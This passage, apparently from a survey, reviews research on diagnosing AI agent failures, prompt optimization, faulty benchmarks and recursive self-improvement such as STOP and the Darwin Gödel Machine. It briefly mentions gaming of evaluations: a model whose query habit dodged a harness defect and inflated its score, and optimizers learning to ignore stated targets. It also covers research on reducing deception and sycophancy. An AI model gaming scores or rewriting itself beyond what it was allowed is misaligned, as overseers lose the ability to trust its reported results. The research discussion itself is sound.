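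Chen and colleagues measured the agreement among their three annotators, all of whom had at least a year's experience of debugging such systems. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the actual disagreement with the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Before any discussion, the annotators reached 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. An alpha of 0.64 means they disagreed about the step 36% as often as they would have by chance. Under a common convention, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.8 and tentative ones require about 0.67, so the step labels fall slightly short of the lower threshold.

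The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. This gives each run a single label, but all three annotators could agree on a wrong one. A model that matched every label could therefore still be wrong about why some runs failed.

### Information inside the model

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the relevant information or because they don't use it when they answer. They studied seven small open models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each step in a log, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether a step was the one the annotators blamed.

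With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14%. The probe also beat prompting for the other six models. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They narrowed it with a method called grafting, which looks for parts of the model that focus on the failing step and connects their signal to the parts that determine the answer. Grafting raised Qwen 7B's score to 30% on the short logs, but only to 11% on the long logs, where prompting got 7%.

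The probe has an advantage over the prompted model because it trains on other, labeled logs. It could learn which agents or positions in the log are likely to be blamed without representing why the run failed. A classifier given only the agent's name and the step number would show how much these patterns explain, but the study doesn't include one.

The result is also weak evidence about the models that developers would choose as optimizers. With an ordinary prompt, Opus 5 found the right step in 51% of the short logs, more than any of the small models did with a probe. Grafting requires access to a model's internal computation, which companies that rent a model don't have.

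### A plausible diagnosis can be wrong

In the ticket example, the target model labeled five cancellation requests as "billing". The optimizer model attributed the errors to the target model lacking a rule for which label takes priority. But if all five customers complained about the charge first and asked to cancel only at the end, the target model may instead be labeling tickets by whichever issue comes first. Both explanations fit the five traces, and the new rule about cancellations would fix those tickets either way. But if the second explanation is right, a ticket from a customer who mentions a crash before asking about an invoice will still get the wrong label.

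The company can test this by moving the cancellation request to the start of each ticket, changing nothing else, and running the old prompt again. If the labels become correct, sentence order was at least part of the cause. If they don't, that explanation is probably wrong. Rereading the same five traces more carefully might never settle the question, because a trace doesn't show what the model would have done with a different ticket.

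Ma and colleagues automated this kind of test for agents. Their system, DoVer, splits a failed run at each point where the agents made a new plan. For each part, GPT-4o proposes a cause and writes an edit to the coordinating agent's plan or to one of its instructions. DoVer then restores the run to just before the suspected mistake, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each diagnosis.

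The table adds up their results from three sets of tasks on Magentic-One.

| Result of the edit | Diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Confirmed: at least two of the three reruns succeeded | 49 |
| Partly confirmed: the agents followed the edit and got measurably closer | 16 |
| Refuted: the agents followed the edit but got no closer | 46 |
| Inconclusive: mostly because the agents didn't follow the edit | 123 |
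| Total | 234 |

Almost as many diagnoses were refuted as confirmed. In one refuted case, the task was to find the arrival time of the train that had carried the most passengers on a certain day. GPT-4o concluded that the browsing agent had failed to locate a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When DoVer told the agent to open the file, it did so again, and the run still failed. The diagnosis sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't check the log, and a prompt-improvement loop could easily have turned it into a rule about searching harder for files.

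More than half the tests were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't do what the edit required. DoVer told one browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll a page at a time, so rewriting the instructions could not have shown whether the diagnosis was right. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the end and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

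A successful rerun doesn't prove the diagnosis either. Agents behave differently each time, so one that failed might succeed on a second attempt without any edit. If an agent would succeed on 30% of reruns without an edit, a useless edit would pass DoVer's test of two successes in three about 22% of the time. Rerunning from the same point without the edit would show how often the agent succeeds by chance. An edit can also work for a reason other than the one the model gave, for example because it happens to mention a useful website.

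Even so, finding the right place to intervene matters. On 26 failed GAIA tasks from the Who&When set, Ma and colleagues tried two methods that criticize a run only after it ends, then revise the answer or continue for one more round. Neither method fixed any of the tasks. DoVer, which edits the run partway through, succeeded in 17.6% of trials.

### Does reading failures lead to better prompts?

A prompt optimizer could do well with imperfect diagnoses, since the loop keeps a rewrite only if it raises the score. The loop doesn't test whether the diagnosis is true. Zhou and Cheng (*What Should the Reflector See?*, 2026) therefore asked how much the final prompt depends on what the optimizer model reads.

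They ran a search similar to GEPA with nine strategies on five datasets. In each of 20 rounds, the target model answered 20 training questions. Under most strategies, the optimizer model then wrote five new prompts, each based on three of those attempts. The program tested each prompt on the three questions from those attempts and gave the best one a full validation run if it had improved on its parent. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was both the target and the optimizer.

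Some strategies showed the optimizer model only failures, while others showed it a random sample of attempts or a deliberate mix of successes and failures. Two showed it no attempts, so it had to write new prompts from the task description and the current prompt. One of these two tested its rewrites on three questions, as the other strategies did, and the second sent its first rewrite straight to validation.

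The table gives the gains on held-out questions, in points. The last column leaves out LiveBench-Math, a set of competition and advanced mathematics problems.

| Strategy | Average gain, five datasets | LiveBench-Math | Average gain, other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8.0 | 33.7 | 1.5 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | 7.5 | 28.2 | 2.3 |
| Alternating blind rewrites and random samples | 5.2 | 12.6 | 3.3 |
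| Random sample, told to keep domain facts | 4.6 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| No attempts shown, rewrites tested | 4.5 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, told to leave out domain facts | 3.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| Random sample | 3.6 | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| Random sample, a judge picks the rewrite | 2.2 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| No attempts shown, rewrites not pretested | 1.4 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, but nearly all of it came from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, this strategy gained less on average than blind rewriting with a quick test. No strategy was best on every dataset. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, every strategy that changed the prompt lowered the score.

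In this setting, testing the rewrites helped more than reading a typical batch of attempts. Adding the three-question test to blind rewriting raised the average gain by 3.1 points. With the same test in place, showing the optimizer model a random sample of attempts lowered the average gain by 0.8 points compared with blind rewriting. However, reading failures made a large difference on one dataset, so it can be very useful when the failures point to something a prompt can fix.

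The differences in the table are less certain than they may look. Zhou and Cheng ran only one search for each strategy and dataset, and a repeat could produce quite different prompts. On GPQA, the strategy with a judge kept the starting prompt unchanged, yet it scored 1.1 points higher than the same prompt did in a separate test. Gaps of about a point are therefore not evidence that one strategy is better than another.

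The larger limitation is the optimizer model. A 9-billion-parameter model with extended reasoning switched off may be unable to learn much from three failed attempts at a hard problem, whereas Opus 5 might find the error and write a useful rule. The study shows that reading failures doesn't automatically help, but it can't show how much it would help a stronger model.

### Looking again without new information

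People are also imperfect at finding causes, but one experiment suggests that they benefit more than language models do from reconsidering their answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked people and five language models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. The tasks were guessing the score that went with a film review, choosing answers to mathematics questions, and reasoning about the order of events.

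People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% on the mathematics questions and from 38% to 40% on the questions about time. No model improved consistently. On the mathematics questions, the models' accuracy rose or fell by less than two points. On the film ratings, all five models moved further from the true score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with the smallest average squared error, which grew from 1.59 to 2.06.

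Tao and colleagues also ran each model ten times before and after revision and expressed the change in bits. For the mathematics questions, the formula amounts to

gain = log₂(p₂ / p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that gave the right answer before and after. If a model was right in six runs out of ten and then in three, the gain is log₂(0.5), or −1 bit. The measured gains were close to zero on mathematics and clearly negative on the film ratings. A second look at the mathematics questions had about the same effect as asking again from scratch.

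When the models revised each other's film ratings, they usually made the ratings worse too. Tao and colleagues think the models shift an answer towards what they would normally produce, whether or not the answer contains an error. Chen's study of rewriting without feedback found the same drift in skill documents.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because they started with larger errors on the film ratings and so had more room to improve. After revising, the average person was still less accurate than four of the five models had been on their first attempt. The five models are now old, though Tao and colleagues report that newer GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

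This experiment concerns answers, not prompts, and its models lacked information that an optimizer model normally has, such as which attempts failed and often why the scoring program rejected them. That information should help a model find where a change is needed, but it may not be enough to produce the right change. When Tao and colleagues told the models which answers were wrong, some found the correct answer more often than random reshuffling would, and others less often.

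### When reading does seem to help

The best evidence that a model can work out why another model failed comes from Lumer and colleagues, whose searches found better prompts with detailed feedback than with a single overall score. Their optimizer model, GPT-5.5, is much better at interpreting failures than Qwen3.5-9B. It also had less to infer from the trace, because the scoring program's feedback already contained part of the diagnosis.

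Results are more mixed for agents that investigate failures themselves. ReASearch, the agent from *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, clearly beat GEPA on Terminal-Bench, but other margins in that paper are small. For example, a score of 52.0% against 49.3% is a difference of four tasks out of 150. ReASearch also does far more reasoning than GEPA's optimizer model, so better diagnosis may explain only part of its lead. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, optimizers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to produce smaller gains.

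An optimizer model that reads only failures can misread them, as GEPA's did on the school mathematics problems in *Reflection in the Dark*. Contrastive reflection improves on this by giving the optimizer a comparison. *ContraPrompt*, for example, compares a failed attempt with a successful retry at the same task. If the failed attempt searched for a film's title and the successful one searched for its producer, the difference suggests a rule about what to search for. The comparison narrows the possible causes, because anything the two attempts share is unlikely to explain why only one failed.

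Two attempts at a long task usually differ in many ways, and most of the differences don't matter. A successful attempt may have used a different search query from the failed one, but it may also have used more steps, checked a second source and phrased its answer differently. To test whether the query mattered, a developer can restore the failed run to the point just before the search, change only the query and run it several times, then compare the results with the same number of unedited reruns.

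## What do people add by reading the failures?

An optimizer model that reads a failed attempt looks for a change that would have raised the score, and it normally takes the tasks and the scoring rule as given. A person reading the same trace may notice that the answer was right and the scoring program was wrong, or that the task was impossible with those tools. In error analysis, a person does this systematically by reading a sample of traces, noting what went wrong in each, grouping the notes by type of failure, and counting how many fall into each group.

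### The procedure

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. They teach a course on the subject, so they have an interest in saying so, but their instructions are specific. In the version they revised in September 2026, the steps are:

1. Collect traces that represent real use. A product with no users yet can start with invented requests.
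2. Have an expert in the subject read traces and write free notes on them, without a list of categories. Noting the first failure in each trace is usually enough, because one early error can cause several later ones. The expert should annotate at least 30 traces before looking at any suggestions from an agent.
3. Group similar notes into kinds of failure and count each kind. A language model can help with the grouping.
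4. Let an agent search the remaining traces for likely examples of each kind, and accept or reject what it finds. Stop when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones.

Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied traces, which can still leave out rare failures. A failure that occurs in 3% of traces has a 40% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 30 and a 5% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100. One that occurs in 1% of traces will be missing from a random sample of 100 more than a third of the time.

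The counts show which failures are common, but the developer still has to decide what to repair:

- If the answer was acceptable, the scoring rule or the reference answer is at fault.
- If experts would disagree about the right answer, or the agent had no way to find it, the task is at fault.
- If a tool returned wrong or incomplete data, the tool is at fault.
- If the model had the information but no instruction covered the case, the prompt is at fault.

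If the prompt already covered the case clearly, repeating the instruction may not help, and the developer may need a check in code or a stronger model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives two tests for a task: two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and the developer should have at least one known answer that passes every check.

### Fifty failures, eighteen of them correct

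Suppose the company with the support tickets also builds an agent that answers questions about bills. It runs the agent on 200 old questions, and a program compares each reply with the answer staff gave at the time. The agent fails 50, and an accountant reads the failed traces and groups them.

| What happened | Failures | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave the right amount in another form, such as "$1,200" for "$1,200.00" | 11 | Scoring rule |
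| The agent correctly subtracted a credit that staff had overlooked | 7 | Reference answers |
| The agent quoted the list price to a customer with a discount | 12 | Prompt |
| The invoice search returned only the last 12 months | 11 | Tool |
| The customer had two accounts and didn't say which one | 5 | Task |
| Assorted mistakes, each seen once | 4 | Unclear |

Eighteen of the answers marked as failures were correct. If all 150 passes were also correct, the agent was right 168 times out of 200, or 84% of the time, although it scored 75%.

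An optimizer model that relied on the scores would find three patterns it could fix by editing the prompt. It would tell the agent to write every amount to the cent, which makes no difference to customers, and to apply discounts, which helps 12 of them. To match the staff's answers on the seven accounts with credits, it would also add something like "Report the invoice total before credits," and the agent would then tell those seven customers that they owe more than they do.

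| Version | Score | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, original scoring | 150 (75%) | 168 (84%) |
| Loop's three rules, original scoring | 180 (90%) | 173 (86.5%) |
| Discount rule only, corrected scoring | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |

If every rule works perfectly, the loop raises the score by 15 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 2.5. The accountant's version also scores 90% but has seven fewer wrong answers. A held-out test would not reveal the difference if staff had overlooked credits in its examples too. Wahi's contract-checking loop made this mistake when it deleted correct tax rules because of one mislabeled contract.

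The accountant read only failures, so they would have missed any wrong answers among the 150 passes. A sample for error analysis should therefore include some passes.

### Finding out what you want by looking

The accountant knew what a correct bill was before reading anything, but for many tasks people don't start with such a clear standard. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people change their criteria as they grade outputs, which it calls "criteria drift."

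The researchers built a tool called EvalGen. A language model proposes criteria and writes checks for them, a person marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match the person's marks. Nine professionals who had built such systems each used it for up to 40 minutes. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

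Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by rejecting any answer with an entry that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided that most entries being proper nouns was enough.

People could also agree on the wording of a criterion but mean different things by it. Every participant had a rule against hashtags. One took it to mean that a tweet containing "#Nike" should not produce an entry for Nike. Another accepted "Nike" as long as the hash sign was removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched only the second participant's grades.

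This is a problem for any loop that starts from a fixed scoring rule, because a new prompt can produce kinds of output that nobody anticipated when writing the rule. *Who Validates the Validators?* argues that the criteria would not settle with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A company would therefore need to look at new outputs after a successful search, even if it had written careful criteria beforehand.

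But some of this drift may be people lowering their standards. Accepting "most" entries instead of "all" is easier for the model to satisfy, and the study doesn't show whether those two participants had discovered what they wanted or had become used to what they were getting. One participant also admitted to giving some outputs bad grades to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think the outputs were bad. Grading the first outputs again under the final criteria would remove some of the inconsistency, but it wouldn't show which criteria were right.

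The researchers also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automated system that chooses criteria without human input. On descriptions of Amazon products, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. Human input made no difference to accuracy on summaries of medical calls, where EvalGen's three checks caught only 33% of the bad outputs, the same as SPADE's five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them labeled the outputs, so the criteria probably suited the labels better than a stranger's would have.

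### When the test was wrong

The largest documented cases of people discovering a faulty measure by reading failures come from software benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

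In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't give. In another 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven had other faults. One problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed only that bug and failed.

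The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full benchmark of 500, but 362 of the 500 were not audited. In a loop that optimizes a coding agent, the 82 make up a large share of the failures that the optimizer model would read, so they matter more than 16% suggests.

Human reviewers had missed these faults when OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, even though three experts checked each of the 1,699 candidate problems from which the 500 were selected. By 2026, reviewers could concentrate on problems that a strong model kept failing, and more of them looked at each problem. Anthropic similarly advises that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many attempts.

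Anthropic's example is CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the scoring program rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that randomness in some tasks made an exact match impossible. After fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point rise came from the harness. It also describes tasks in METR's time-horizon tests that instructed models to reach a certain score, although the scoring code required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost credit, and a prompt optimizer working on those tasks could have learned to tell the model to ignore stated targets.

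Reading successful runs also exposed faults in the evaluations. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large improvement in a new model. He read the transcripts and found that the model tended to limit the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the defect.

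Models can do part of this auditing too. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Coding agents investigated them by running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

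| Problem found | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests that let incomplete work pass, as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers marked more tasks as broken than the agents did and were more than twice as likely to say the tests were too easy to pass. OpenAI interprets the agents' results as conservative. No independent standard shows whether the engineers were right about the additional tasks, and they could consult the agents' analysis after forming their own view. Because both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, so human review had again approved a benchmark too early.

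### An expert prompt writer against DSPy

The case for people is much weaker when it comes to writing the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a contest between an experienced prompt engineer and DSPy, the framework that optimizes prompts automatically. The task was to recognize posts whose writers felt trapped, which can be a sign that someone is at risk. The score was F1, which combines two measures:

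F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong in the category. Recall is the share of the category's posts that the model flags.

The engineer tried many variations on a development set. The best prompt, which had ten worked examples with reasoning, scored an F1 of 0.53. It also contained an email from a professor about the project, which the engineer had accidentally pasted in twice. Nobody could explain why removing the second copy lowered F1 by 0.07, or why replacing the names in the email with random ones lowered it by 0.08.

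DSPy searched for a prompt over 16 rounds, using GPT-4 and the same development set. Its best prompt had 15 labeled examples and one example with reasoning, and reached an F1 of 0.548 on the test set, with precision of 0.385 and recall of 0.952. *The Prompt Report* says this prompt did much better than the engineer's prompts on the same test.

The engineer had also told the model to flag a post only if the writer explicitly said they felt trapped. Experts on the subject later pointed out that people often express this indirectly, so the instruction was wrong. DSPy's prompt did without it. But the experts also said that recall probably matters more than precision here, because missing a person at risk is worse than a false alarm. F1, the score DSPy was maximizing, gives the two equal weight. DSPy couldn't detect that this was the wrong score, and the engineer hadn't noticed either, so catching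 the problem took someone who understood what the labels were for.

*The Prompt Report* concludes that automation combined with human revision worked best. That conclusion rests on one engineer, one task and one old model, and the human revision of the DSPy setup was slight. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) tested DSPy on five more uses. Some gains were minor, and the largest was a rise in accuracy from 46.2% to 64.0% on a prompt-evaluation task. In an agent that routes requests, DSPy improved a poorly performing prompt from 85% to 90%. Neither rise shows what an expert would have achieved from the same starting prompt.

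### Automated researchers against 28 people

A larger contest concerned training methods, which bear on prompts only indirectly because they change a model's weights. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to make small open models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again.

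Chen and colleagues measured each method's normalized gain, the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, on three to five benchmarks. They combined the gains with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would get zero, though its ordinary average would be 40%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also got zero.

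For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150.

The rules favoured the agents, which could repair a method after seeing a low score, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test. This matters a great deal with a geometric mean, because failure on one benchmark cancels success on the others. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it, while each problem had only about four human ideas.

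Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%, averaged over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic regards the results "less as a direct comparison and more as evidence for a workflow" in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them. The experiment didn't test that workflow, because nobody refined the agents' methods.

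Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no detectable difference. All the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, and those given a human idea could drop it if something else worked better, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of human ideas in general. But it suggests that an expert's advice on where to start may add nothing when the problem is well studied and has a clear score.

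People still decided what the agents would optimize. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They also used several benchmarks for each problem, and found that optimizing on one did not produce methods that worked elsewhere. In an earlier study of automated research, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

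### Judgment and habit

People have the strongest claim to deciding what counts as success, because they set the standard. A company has to decide whether missing a person at risk is worse than raising a false alarm, or whether a support agent may give a refund outside the policy. A model can list the options and their consequences, but there is no score to settle the choice. People also seem to be better at noticing broken tests, though the SWE-Bench Pro audit suggests agents already find most of the ones people find.

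People may do other parts of the work out of habit. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), published on Husain's website, lists four jobs that developers should not hand over: the first reading of traces, the final check of the failure categories, the labels used to test a judge, and the search for root causes. It supports this with plausible examples rather than measurements. For instance, a model might file complaints about "lag" under general performance and hide a recurring problem with slow replies.

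Criteria drift is a good reason for developers to do the first reading themselves. If a model writes the notes, the developer gets a list of failures but doesn't find out that their criteria were wrong. It is also sensible to check by hand the labels used to evaluate a judge, since a lenient judge would otherwise be used to help validate itself.

The argument that people are needed to find root causes is weaker. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* claims that only a person will spot, for example, a bug that appears when users paste data from Excel. But an agent that searched thousands of traces for what the failures had in common might well find such a bug sooner than a person who read 100. Expert annotators also often disagree about causes. Rerunning an attempt with one thing changed gives better evidence than the opinion of a person or an agent.

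None of these studies compares experts and optimizers under equal conditions. *The Prompt Report* comes closest, but with only one engineer. A proper comparison would give several experts and several optimizer runs the same starting prompt, traces and number of test runs. A third group would combine experts with optimizers. People who didn't know where each prompt came from would then grade its results on new tasks. The rules that remained after Lumer and colleagues cut down an optimized prompt can't substitute for this comparison, because a model wrote them.

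According to Anthropic, manual review is slow, its coverage is uneven, and reviewers can be tired or inconsistent. The experts who labeled the Who&When logs took 27 minutes per log, and at that rate 100 traces would take 45 hours. Noting the first visible failure should be faster than agreeing on its cause, but few companies would have time to do it after every round of a search.

### Dividing the work

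Husain and Shankar's revised method saves time by choosing which traces the person reads. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool called Error Discovery that works this way. As the person annotates traces, an agent updates the list of failure kinds, checks earlier traces for each new kind and uses the annotations so far to choose the next trace. The agent may look for failures like those the person has already described and neglect other kinds, so some traces should still be chosen at random.

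Other systems require a person's approval at a particular point. Microsoft's optimizer requires it at the end, before a new version goes into use. Shen and colleagues put the decision near the beginning in HarnessOpt, an extension of SkillOpt-Lite that can edit an agent's code as well as its skill document. The system first runs all the training tasks with the original harness. An agent then searches the logs for faults that affect many tasks, such as a missing tool, and proposes changes to the tools, the memory and the way the program controls the model. The user must approve this proposal before the system changes the structure of the code.

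After that, the loop runs without anyone's approval. It may edit only certain files, and the system can undo any edit. Each new version must compile and pass a five-task trial before full validation. A tiny gain in the score isn't enough unless a finer-grained measure also improves. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-nano scored 66.2% with an optimized skill alone and 77.6% when the harness was optimized too. Shen and colleagues didn't run the system without the approval step, so these scores don't show whether that step helped.

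Early approval takes little of the user's time and can stop a bad design before many later edits depend on it. But the proposal covers only the harness, not whether the tasks and scores are right. The owner of the billing agent could approve a sensible plan to repair the invoice search and still not learn that 18 of the 50 replies scored as failures were correct. To find that out, someone would have to open the traces before the search for a better harness began and compare the replies with the customers' accounts.

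## Does the improvement compound when agents improve themselves?

In most prompt loops, the optimizer model stays the same. After ten rounds the ticket company may have a much better prompt for sorting tickets, but its optimizer model is no better at writing prompts than it was in the first round. This is called repeated optimization, while in recursive self-improvement the loop also improves the improver, which is whatever proposes the changes: the optimizer model and its own instructions, tools and code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

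### How to test an improver

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the experiment that separates the two, called a swap test. Researchers give an earlier improver and a later one the same starting system and budget, then compare the results on held-out tasks.

Suppose the ticket company's loop had also rewritten the optimizer model's instructions. The company could give the old and new optimizers an unfamiliar job, such as writing a prompt for answering questions about bills, with 1,000 rollouts each, and then compare the two finished prompts on 200 new questions. If the new optimizer's prompt scores higher in several repeats, the new optimizer is better at improving prompts. The job should be unfamiliar because an optimizer whose notes already contain the cancellation rule would score higher on tickets by copying it. Chen and colleagues rejected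 one study's comparison for a similar reason, since the later improver reused parts of earlier solutions.

Comparing early and late rounds of a single run doesn't show whether the improvement compounds. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero, where any improver can raise the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If the old improver works on the first system and the new improver works on the second, the new one looks eight times as good, even though the two are equally skilled.

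### Why gains usually level off

Suppose the ticket sorter scores 50 out of 100 and no change of prompt could raise it above 75, so the headroom is 25 points. An improver that recovers 40% of the remaining headroom in each round gains 10 points, then 6, then 3.6. Each gain is 0.6 times the one before. With a first gain of g and a constant factor q below 1, the total gain after n rounds is

g + gq + gq² + … + gqⁿ⁻¹ = g × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

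As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g / (1 − q), which is 10 / 0.4 = 25 points. The score would never pass 75, even if the loop kept improving it forever.

Now suppose the improver itself gets better, recovering 40% of the remaining headroom in the first round, then 50%, 60% and 70%.

| Round | Gain with a fixed improver | Gain with an improver that gets better |
|---|---|---|
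| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Score after four rounds | 71.8 | 74.1 |

The gains shrink in both columns, so shrinking gains don't prove that an improver has stopped getting better.

Gains grow from round to round only if the improver gets better faster than the headroom shrinks. If it recovers a share p of the headroom in one round, the next gain is larger only if the next share is above p / (1 − p). After a round at 40%, the next share would have to be above 67%, and the one after that above 200%, which is impossible. An improver that started at 2% could produce growing gains for many rounds but would eventually use up the headroom. Lasting acceleration therefore also needs new headroom, for example from a stronger model or from permission to change more of the system.

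Chen and colleagues report results from ECG-RSI, a self-improving system that works on heart recordings. The system gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on external benchmarks in three successive rounds, but its scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks in the last round. The second gain was 23% of the first and the third was 13% of the second, so the gains shrank by a larger factor the second time. Over the same rounds, the error rate on the data used to guide the loop fell from 40% to 21%.

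### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

An early experiment included both the recursion and a form of the swap test. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that takes a piece of code and a scoring rule, prompts GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since this improver is itself a piece of code, the researchers could run it on its own source. They scored each new improver by what it did for other programs:

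score of I = average of uᵢ(I(sᵢ)) over the practice tasks

Here sᵢ is the starting solution to task i, I(sᵢ) is the improver's revised solution, and uᵢ is the task's scoring rule. Each round's improver then wrote the improver for the next round.

The practice task was to work out a hidden rule from strings of bits, some of which were mislabeled. With GPT-4, average performance on new instances rose over the first few rounds. Some of the rewritten improvers used beam search, which develops several of the best attempts at once. Others used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse attempt to escape a dead end.

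After four rounds, Zelikman and colleagues compared one of the better improvers with the original on five tasks the loop hadn't used.

| New task | Original improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Finding the hidden rule without mislabeled strings | 59.3% | 81.7% |
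| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

Both improvers started from the same solutions, so this is evidence that the later one was better at improving programs. But the test covered only one selected improver and small puzzles, and the original improver was little more than a prompt and a rule for picking the best reply. Zelikman and colleagues also point out that an improver that does well on other tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

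Recursion can also compound damage. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Mixtral, an open model, also got worse. A weak model can write a change that looks reasonable but breaks the improver, and the next round starts from the broken version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved from short programs to complete coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

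It starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

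Keeping low scorers helped. The best agent's line of descent on SWE-bench includes two agents that did worse than their parents.

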